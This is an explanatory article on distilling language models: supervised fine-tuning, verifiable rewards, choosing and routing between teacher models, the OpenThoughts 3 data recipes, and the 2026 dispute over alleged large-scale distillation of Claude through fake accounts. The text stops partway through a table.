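# Training language models on the outputs of stronger models: distillation and its limits for hard-to-verify answers

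## Teachers, students and answers that can be checked

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. With language models, the teacher is usually stronger. The student learns either from the text the teacher writes or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Developers use distillation to make small models that behave like large ones, to pass on particular skills such as mathematics, and to produce training examples that people would otherwise have to write.

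Much recent progress came from another method, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. This works for arithmetic and computer code, but not directly for explanations, because no program can reliably tell a good explanation from a bad one. A teacher that explains things well can still supply examples, so distillation is an obvious candidate for such tasks. How well it suits them depends on what a student learns from a teacher and what it takes to check an answer.

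### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model on a very large amount of existing text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0.

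Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given the prompt "In how many orders can five books stand on a shelf?", it may well continue with another exam question, because in exam papers one question often follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Post-training is everything that developers do after pretraining to close this gap.

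OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, each of which used a different kind of data. Forty contractors wrote and ranked answers. The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained GPT-3 to predict the written answers token by token, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

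In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the order and changed the later steps. Tülu 3 is an open pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data, code and models so that others could repeat the work. Its middle stage uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called the verifier checks each answer the model writes, and the model receives a reward only if the answer is correct. For the bookshelf question, SFT needs a written-out solution, preference training needs two solutions of unequal quality, and RLVR needs only the final answer, 120.

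In the largest Tülu 3 model, preference training mainly improved how graders rated chat answers, while RLVR mainly improved correctness in math. Preference training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often graders prefer its chat answers to a rival's, from 30.4 after SFT to 49.8. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and the AlpacaEval 2 score to 51.4.

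### Copying probabilities, copying text

The original form of distillation predates chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) aimed to transfer what a large image or speech classifier had learned to a small one. Ordinary training gives a classifier only the right label for each example. A trained classifier also assigns some probability to every wrong label, and those probabilities are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than its being mistaken for a carrot. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained the small network to match all of the large network's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

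Write *q*(*k*) for the teacher's probability of option *k* and *p*(*k*) for the student's. Training then minimises the cross-entropy

−Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*).

This sum equals a constant that depends only on the teacher, plus the KL divergence from *q* to *p*, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Reducing the sum therefore brings the two distributions closer together. However, a confident teacher gives wrong options probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect the sum. The solution was to divide the raw scores of both networks by a "temperature" above 1 before converting them into probabilities. This flattens the distributions, so the small differences between wrong options have more effect on the sum.

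On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

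A language model faces a classification of this kind at every token. After "5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 =" a teacher might put nearly everything on 120, a little on 24 and 25, which are natural slips, and next to nothing on "Tuesday". Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the 2015 method to machine translation in just this way, matching probabilities word by word along existing sentences. They also tried something simpler:

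1. Train a teacher.
2. Have the teacher translate every sentence in the training set.
3. Train the student on those translations as if people had written them.

On English to German, the simpler method, training on the teacher's sentences, helped the student much more than matching the teacher's probabilities. When the student always chose its most probable next word, training on the sentences added 4.2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, and matching probabilities added 0.7. The gap narrowed when the student could search through several candidate sentences, and with that kind of search the two methods scored about the same on a smaller Thai-to-English dataset. Kim and Rush suspected that a small student does better when it concentrates on what the teacher would most likely write than when it tries to cover everything the teacher might write. Consistent with this,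 the student's top translation took up 16.9 per cent of its total probability on average, compared with 0.9 per cent without distillation.

They had the teacher search for its single most probable sentence. Teams that distil language models now commonly sample the teacher's answers at random instead, and many samples together provide an estimate of the teacher's distribution over whole answers. Either way, the third step is ordinary SFT, except that the text comes from the teacher.

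To match a teacher's probabilities, a team needs access to them, which in practice mostly means using a model whose weights it can run. The teacher and student usually also have to split text into the same tokens. Training on the teacher's text works even if the teacher is a black box behind a paid service, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. When people in the industry say that one company has "distilled" another's model, they generally mean that it trained on text that the other company's model produced.

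### Who writes the examples

InstructGPT learned from answers that people wrote. A year later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed in *Alpaca* that a model could write such answers cheaply. They started from 175 human-written examples, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for under $500, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta on them for less than another $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, but the judges were five of the student authors, and they looked at short everyday tasks such as writing emails. Alpaca had plainly picked up its teacher's style, but the group reported that it often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003, and gave the example of a wrong capital for Tanzania.

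The datasets then grew unevenly. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts Alpaca at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 at about 500 million tokens over roughly a million prompts, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens over 1.2 million prompts. From Tülu 3 to OpenThoughts 3, the text grew twentyfold while the number of prompts rose only slightly. The extra length is mostly reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Copying these traces became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and smaller models trained on its outputs in January 2025.

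In 2026 some labs also switched to using several specialist teachers for one student. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, and then distilled them all into one model. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the same method in several leading models and note that some labs still don't use it. In November, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cited four reports on frontier models trained this way.

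Models replaced human writers at the SFT stage partly because they are cheaper and faster, but that was already true of earlier models that were too unreliable to help much. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the textbook behind the course, Lambert says the change came with models of GPT-4's class, which began to write better answers than most people can produce in bulk. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

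Models have been slower to replace people as a source of preference data than at other stages of training, though price alone would have favoured replacing them here first. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt, and a model's less than a cent. The obstacle is that models' preferences are consistent but biased (models tend to favour their own writing, for instance), while people's are noisy but not very biased. Averaging over many examples removes noise but not bias. Lambert offers this as a rule of thumb, and the evidence is mixed. Academic studies often find the two sources about equally good, some get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model, and the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

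### A question for a program and a question for a reader

Five books can be arranged on a shelf in 120 ways, because any of the five can go first, any of the remaining four second, and so on (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A program can grade an answer to this question in a fraction of a millisecond by comparing the last number in it with 120. But because the program checks only that number, it also gives full marks to an answer that reaches 120 by bad reasoning, such as multiplying the five books by the 24 hours in a day.

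Now take a different request: *Explain why the worst-scoring schools tend to score better the next year even if nothing changes.* The phenomenon is regression to the mean, and a sound answer could run like this:

> A school's average score in any one year depends partly on how good the school is and partly on luck, such as which children were in that year group or whether half of them had a cold on the day. The schools with the lowest scores tend to be both weaker and unluckier than average. The next year they are still weaker, but their luck is on average neither good nor bad, so the group's scores rise part of the way back towards the middle.

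Here is a fluent wrong one:

> A place at the bottom of the table puts pressure on a school to improve. Heads and teachers review what went wrong, give more time to struggling pupils and prepare more carefully for the next test. Schools in the middle are under no such pressure. The extra effort raises the following year's results, which is why the lowest-scoring schools tend to gain the most.

A reader who knows some statistics can see the mistake. The request rules out any change, but the answer attributes the rise to one. Effort also cannot explain why the same pattern appears in reverse. Schools at the bottom this year tended to score better last year, before anyone had a bad result to react to.

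People make this mistake in practice. Researchers quoted in Education Week (2001) estimated that 50 to 80 per cent of the year-to-year change in schools' average scores was temporary. Chile gave extra resources to schools because their average scores were low, and *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores* (Chay, McEwan and Urquiola, 2003) found that the programme helped, but that the usual methods of evaluation had greatly overstated its effect. So "the schools improved because somebody did something" can be partly true of a real case, which makes it harder to spot as a mistaken answer to this question.

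Suppose somebody tries to write a grading program anyway. It could look for the phrase "regression to the mean", but the sound answer never uses it, and the wrong answer could pick it up in one extra clause without becoming any less wrong. It could count the words that an answer shares with a model solution, but both answers talk about schools, scores and next year. Handing the job to another language model does not settle the matter either. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an open model without special training gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that a human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. (Judge models had already filtered those critiques, so the sample leaned somewhat towards the deceptive kind.)

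### Degrees of checking

These two requests differ in how easily their answers can be checked. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, and so easy to train for: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The bookshelf question has all but the last, since 119 is as wrong as 7. The schools question has little more than the first, and that agreement is among people who know the subject. A careful reading takes a minute or two, readers cost money, and two readers may disagree about whether a half-clear paragraph deserves credit.

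Answers are easiest to check when there is an answer key. Code with good test cases is a little harder. Reading code for errors is tedious, whereas the tests will catch most of them at once, but code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought of. Wei stresses that somebody has to prepare keys and tests in advance, so people can make a task easier to verify by doing that work. Wei also points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

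When tests can't check an answer, agreement with experts can still be measured. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes much work in healthcare and business as hard to check, because answers have no standard form and the judges who grade them are slow and expensive. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, collected 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, had experts rate how good each argument was, and tested how closely models' ratings matched. The experts agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them, but their ratings were still noisy enough that a model with flawless judgement would score only about 85 out of 100.

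Contested questions are the hardest to verify. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from other tasks by the source of the uncertainty. Some tasks are uncertain only because information is missing, and supplying it would settle the answer. On contested questions, such as whether a poem is moving, people would still disagree even if they had all the information. More information would settle the schools question, which is hard to verify only because there is no easy procedure for checking the answer.

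In the discussion under the essay *can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the tools available for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking it involves. Relativity took a great conceptual leap, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could test its predictions. By that standard, the fact behind the schools question is easy to check, since it follows from a short proof and a simulation of a thousand imaginary schools reproduces it in seconds. It is harder to check whether a particular paragraph explains how luck and selection lead to the rise in scores or only sounds as if it does.

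## Choosing a teacher: fit, access and permission

Before a team can train a student on the bookshelf question or the schools question, it has to choose a model to write the answers. Even the strongest model available can be the wrong choice if this particular student doesn't learn well from it, if the team doesn't have enough access to it for the kind of training planned, or if its owner doesn't allow other people to train on its outputs.

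### When the weaker model teaches better

Many open reasoning datasets use DeepSeek-R1 as their teacher because that is standard practice. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the paper behind OpenThoughts 3. They gave the same questions to R1 and two smaller models, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They then trained copies of one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 31,600 answers from a single teacher, and averaged each copy's scores on eight tests of maths, code and science.

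| Teacher | Student's average after coding questions | Student's average after maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

R1 is the stronger model on benchmarks, outscoring QwQ-32B by 9 points on CodeElo (programming contests), 8 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 23 on JEEBench (an Indian engineering entrance exam). Yet students trained on R1's answers averaged lower than those trained on QwQ's, by 1.9 points when the training questions were about coding and 2.6 when they were about maths. These gaps are small, but each average has a standard error of about half a point, so chance variation in the test scores is unlikely to explain them. R1 was still the better teacher for some skills. Students trained on its coding answers did better at science than those trained on QwQ's, and students trained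 on R1's maths answers did better at code.

The student trained on Phi-4's coding answers scored 0.5 on the code tests. That looks more like a fault, perhaps in the format of the answers, than weak teaching. It is a good reason to try a teacher on a small scale before paying for a million answers.

Guha and colleagues measured which teacher worked, but not why. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on two existing explanations for why strong models can make poor teachers. Their answers may be too complex for a small student, and they may be too unlike anything the student would write itself. Suppose one teacher answers the bookshelf question by multiplying 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, with a line on why, and another says that the orderings of five books form the symmetric group S₅, which has 5! elements. Both answers are right, but a small student can adopt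 the first almost unchanged, while it may learn only to mention symmetric groups from the second.

Another possible explanation is that QwQ-32B and the student in the OpenThoughts comparison may write alike because both come from the Qwen team. The experiment used only one student, which isn't enough to separate this explanation from the others.

### Putting a number on fit

Zhang and colleagues measure how easily a student could learn an answer by asking how probable the student already finds it:

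learnability = (1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*t*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, and *p*(*t*) is the probability the student gives to token *t* after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. The score is the supervised fine-tuning penalty with its sign flipped, averaged over the answer. If the student gives a typical token a probability of 0.8, the score is about −0.22. At 0.3 it is about −1.20, and the answer is harder to learn. The calculation uses only the student's probabilities, so it works even when the teacher provides only text.

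Learnability alone would be a terrible guide. The wrong answer to the schools question, the one about pressure on heads and teachers, would probably score well, because it is a familiar sort of story that the student half expects. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second score for quality and combine the two, after putting them on a common scale:

total = (1 − α) × quality + α × learnability

The weight α sets how much learnability counts. For maths problems, such as the bookshelf one, quality is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. For general requests, such as the one about schools, quality is a reward model's rating, and the reward model may also rate the pressure story too highly.

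A team could have every teacher answer every prompt and keep the answer with the highest total. With 20 teachers and 100,000 prompts, that means writing two million answers and throwing away 1.9 million. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, PerSyn, avoids most of this work:

1. All the teachers answer a sample of 2,500 prompts.
2. The formula above ranks the teachers on each of those prompts.
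3. A small model, the router, learns to predict the rankings from the prompts alone.
4. The router sends each prompt to the teacher it expects to do best, and only that teacher answers.

In step 3, the router gives each teacher a score for the prompt. If teacher A scores *a* and teacher B scores *b*, the predicted chance that B beats A is 1/(1 + e^(*a* − *b*)), so a teacher that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent predicted chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match the rankings. Each student needs its own router, since a teacher that suits one student may be a poor match for another.

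The main experiments used five students with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with nineteen candidate teachers for general requests and fifteen for maths. The table gives each student's average score across six benchmarks under three ways of choosing teachers. The middle column shows CAR, an earlier method that picks one teacher for each student by balancing the quality of the teacher's answers against their compatibility with that student.

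| Student | Strongest teacher | Single teacher chosen by CAR | PerSyn's router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.51 | 32.77 | 34.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.82 | 49.21 | 50.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.45 | 31.41 | 32.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.38 | 57.17 | 58.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.37 | 32.99 | 34.81 |

The router won every time. But for four of the five students, most of the improvement over the strongest teacher came from replacing it with a better-suited single teacher, and the router then added between 0.9 and 1.8 points. A team that has no appetite for building routers can get much of the benefit by comparing a few teachers. (Zhang and colleagues report larger-sounding gains, such as 8.7 per cent on a test of following instructions, but those are relative. The score went from 40.61 to 44.16.)

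The router sent more than 95 per cent of prompts to the smaller teachers. Even so, the students' performance fell further when Zhang and colleagues dropped the quality score than when they dropped the learnability score. They also found that the strongest teacher from the student's own family worked better than the strongest teacher overall for four of the five students, the exception being Llama.

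Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that the OpenThoughts team and the team for Olmo, another open pipeline, have struggled to rework their recipes around stronger teachers. The best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

### What the teacher shows

A teacher that suits the student may still hide what the training method needs.

| What the team can see | What it can do with it |
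|---|---|
| Final answers only | Fine-tune on the answers, build preference pairs, or have the teacher grade other models' answers |
| Reasoning traces as well | Fine-tune on the working as well as the answer |
| The teacher's probability for each token | Match the teacher's probabilities, or use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote |

The last row mostly rules out closed teachers. Closed and open models have come to differ on the middle row. Gemini, QwQ and R1 let users read their long reasoning, as Guha and colleagues note, but some providers now withhold their models' reasoning. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its Claude models now summarise their reasoning before responding, partly to make transcripts less useful for training other models. Lambert thinks this matters a great deal, because answers without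 the original reasoning tokens are very hard to train on.

How much a student loses when the teacher's trace is hidden depends on the question. If a teacher answers the bookshelf question with only "120", the student gets one number to memorise. The final answer to the schools question is itself an explanation, so it contains much of what a student needs. But it leaves out any working behind it, such as a first draft that gave pressure on teachers as the cause and the step that ruled this out. That working may be the most useful part for a student that has to learn to reject tempting explanations.

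Price also limits access. In July, Fortune (2026) listed prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. At those prices, generating a dataset as long as OpenThoughts 3, about 10 billion tokens, would cost $500,000 with Fable and $8,700 with DeepSeek V4. These totals exclude failed attempts, and including them would widen the gap in dollars.

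### What the owner allows

Permission depends on the licence if anyone can download the model, and on the terms of use if it is behind a paid service. Stanford researchers limited their Alpaca model to academic research in 2023, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. DeepSeek, by contrast, expressly allows people to train other models on R1's output. Anyone building an open pipeline has an extra reason to check, because they will publish the teacher's answers along with everything else.

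Breaking a company's terms is not automatically illegal. Osmonbekov (2026), writing for Fortune in June, noted that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The main accusers do not object to distillation itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, who called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models.

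The dispute grew through 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

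In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through some 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had no comment.

A month later, the US government made its own accusation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a week Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. Even OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, whose company had complained about distillation since early 2025, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

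Anthropic's September report was much larger in scope. It accused seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

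The totals cover periods too different in length to rank the companies by them. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. The number of exchanges also doesn't equal the number of training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day stretch to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its software for training models.

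On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

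China's foreign ministry called the advisory unfounded and a smear, and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. It also said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had said much the same about Kimi K3 in the summer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in its introduction to a translation of that earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry both denied the distillation and defended it as widespread.

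None of this addresses the claims about which firm had used which model. By 10 September neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had disputed them, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The lack of a denial doesn't prove the claims, but it leaves Anthropic's account as the most detailed one available. That account comes from a competitor and rests on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

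### How much open models owe to closed teachers

Many of the strongest downloadable models come from the accused companies, so the dispute bears on whether other open teams could match those models without a closed teacher.

The three agencies think closed models were essential. They call distillation the core of these firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because the volume of collection shows how much a company wanted the data but doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

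The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both more than six months after R1. DeepSeek could have trained later versions of V3 on their outputs, but only after the period the agencies give.

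Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final result. In Lambert's view, distillation is most useful early in post-training, when around a million prompts with good answers give the student its first reasoning habits. It especially helps a lab entering a field where others are far ahead, as US labs are on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. After this early stage, the team still has to generate and filter more data of its own and train the model extensively with reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that labs use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much for too little benefit.

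Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because Anthropic launched it in June, only about five weeks before K3 came out. The agencies maintain that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 for K3. Anthropic's September report gives that claim little support. It describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Zhipu, which gave up.

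Other parts of Anthropic's evidence fit Lambert's view less well. Lambert plays down the use of Claude in reinforcement learning, arguing that the number of samples was very small. That describes the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February much better than the 12.1 million it counted in two weeks of July. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, Zhipu had it write and check training tasks, and Xiaomi used it to produce data for both reinforcement learning and SFT. Some of this is not distillation in the strict sense, because the student never learns to reproduce Claude's own answers, but it is still help from a closed model in reinforcement learning, where Lambert expects little.

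The argument from shares also has a gap: even if SFT accounts for only a tenth of a model's final score and reinforcement learning for the rest, that tenth may be indispensable. A student that starts without good reasoning habits may rarely reach a right answer, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce. The teacher's importance depends on how the model would have turned out with a different teacher in the early stage. Lambert reasonably replies that an open teacher might have done just as well, since the best teacher is often a smaller model. OpenThoughts offers some support, with a strong student trained on QwQ's answers, but its comparison included no closed teacher, so it cannot show what one would have added.

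Neither side has published the experiment that would settle this. Someone would have to train two copies of the same base model, one on a closed teacher's answers and the other on an open teacher's answers to the same prompts, then put both through identical reinforcement learning and compare them. Anthropic comes nearest, saying its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But it gives no figures, and the finding concerns what distillation can do, so it doesn't show how much Qwen or Kimi gained from it. Lambert gives no figures for the shrinking share either. No one outside the accused companies knows how many of the 151 million exchanges with Alibaba ended up in a training set.

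On the present evidence, several Chinese labs probably trained on large amounts of Claude's output, but it is unproven that their models depend on it. Lambert agrees that the training is likely, and says it is why some Chinese models tell users that they are Claude. A student model trained on enough of a teacher's text will learn to reproduce the teacher's name as well as its reasoning.

Using an open teacher does not fully settle the question of permission. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained the K2 line on GPT-4o's output, some of OpenAI's influence may have reached Inkling indirectly. Critics call this "distillation washing". A team can comply fully with an open teacher's licence and still have no way to trace where the teacher's training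 data came from.

### A short checklist

- **Read the licence or terms before anything else.** Check that they allow training on the output, and publication of it if the dataset will be open. Keep a dated copy.
- **Choose the training method, then the access.** Matching probabilities usually needs a teacher whose weights the team can run. Training on reasoning needs real traces, and a summary is a poor substitute.
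- **Shortlist at least three teachers.** Include one from the student's own family and one that scores below the best.
- **Run a trial with identical prompts.** OpenThoughts used 31,600 examples per teacher. Zhang and colleagues needed answers from every teacher to only 2,500 prompts to train a useful router.
- **Test the student outside the subject of the trial.** R1's maths answers made for weaker mathematicians than QwQ's but better programmers.
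- **Where no answer key exists, have someone who knows the subject read a sample.** The student's own probabilities can favour a familiar mistake, and so can a reward model.
- **Price the whole dataset at the length of answer the teacher actually writes.** A teacher that costs fifty times as much has to be worth more than fifty times as many examples from a cheaper one.

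## Collecting prompts, sampling answers and filtering them

After choosing a teacher, a team still has to collect questions for it and decide which of its answers to train the student on. Many open teams did both by habit, because testing the alternatives is expensive. Guha and colleagues tested them while building OpenThoughts 3 and found no benefit from discarding wrong answers, one of the most common practices.

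They ran more than 1,000 experiments to a common plan:

1. Pick one step of the pipeline, such as where the questions come from, and list the options.
2. For each option, build a dataset of 31,600 questions with answers, leaving every other step alone.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student from the teacher comparison on each dataset.
4. Average each copy's scores on the same eight tests, keep the best option and move on to the next step.

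The dataset size, about 31,600, is the midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. It was small enough to repeat the experiment many times and large enough for differences to show. The group built separate datasets for maths, code and science questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in every step but the last, which compared it with other teacher models.

The plan has two weaknesses. It tests each option only alongside the earlier winners, so it can miss good combinations. It also picks the best of 27 options on the same eight tests, which overstates the winner's performance. As a safeguard, the group held back four other tests until the end. The finished model had the best scores among open-data models of its size on three of them. On the fourth, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 10.2, below the student's 12.7 before any training.

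### Which questions to ask

The group tried 62 sources of questions. People wrote some of the questions, on forums or for contests, and models invented others from scratch. Others were semi-synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them from existing documents such as web pages. The bookshelf question could have come from an exam paper, a model told to invent counting problems, or a model given a page about libraries.

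No kind of source did better than the others. Among the maths sources, the student scored 58.8 on the maths tests when trained on the best model-written set and 58.5 when trained on the best human-written set. But the particular source mattered a great deal. Among the code sources, the student averaged 38.8 over all eight tests when trained on puzzles from a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program, and 21.6 when trained on a set of database questions.

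The next step was to mix the best sources. Each column below gives the student's average when the 31,600 questions came in equal parts from the top one, two, four, eight or sixteen sources.

| Number of sources | Code questions | Maths questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

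Guha and colleagues conclude that the quality of question sources matters more than their variety. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects, because they added sources from the highest-ranked down, which made the sixteen-source mix both more varied and worse on average. Still, the added variety didn't make up for the weaker questions.

A good source can hold millions of questions, too many to answer them all. Two filters for choosing among them worked well, and both use a small model. One has the model rate each question's difficulty and keeps the hardest questions. The other has the model answer each question and keeps those with the longest answers, on the theory that hard questions take more working. The difficulty filter was best for code, with an average of 43.0 against 39.7 for random selection. The length filter was best for maths (41.9 against 35.2) and science (35.9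 against 33.8). Both filters would probably reject the bookshelf question, since it is easy and takes one line to answer.

Neither filter is safe to use without checking what it keeps. In maths, the student trained on the difficulty filter's selection scored 35.5, barely better than with random selection. With the length filter, the student scored 41.9 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, but 6.8 when GPT-4o-mini, a slightly older model from the same company, wrote them. The paper doesn't explain why the second score was so low. Perhaps the longest answers came from garbled questions that made the model repeat itself.

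### Sixteen answers to each question

Large collections contain many copies of the same question. Exact deduplication removes copies with identical wording, and fuzzy deduplication also removes those with nearly identical wording. Repeated sampling puts the same question to the teacher several times, but it produces different answers because the teacher picks its tokens partly at random. For the bookshelf question, the teacher might fill the places from left to right in one answer, and in another start with one book and count the gaps where each new book could go.

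The group tried three levels of deduplication with 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, keeping the total at 31,600 examples. With 16 answers each, the dataset needs only 1,975 questions, about 94 per cent fewer than with one answer each. The student's average score changed little. With exact deduplication, it rose from 35.0 to 36.2 for science and fell from 41.7 to 40.1 for maths. For code without deduplication, it rose from 39.8 to 41.3. Fuzzy deduplication brought no consistent benefit.

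The final recipe uses 16 answers everywhere, even in maths, where one answer per question had scored higher. The reason was scale, since good questions run out long before a teacher runs out of answers. OpenThoughts 3 has 1.2 million examples, so at 16 answers each they come from about 75,000 questions:

| Subject | Examples | Questions (examples ÷ 16) |
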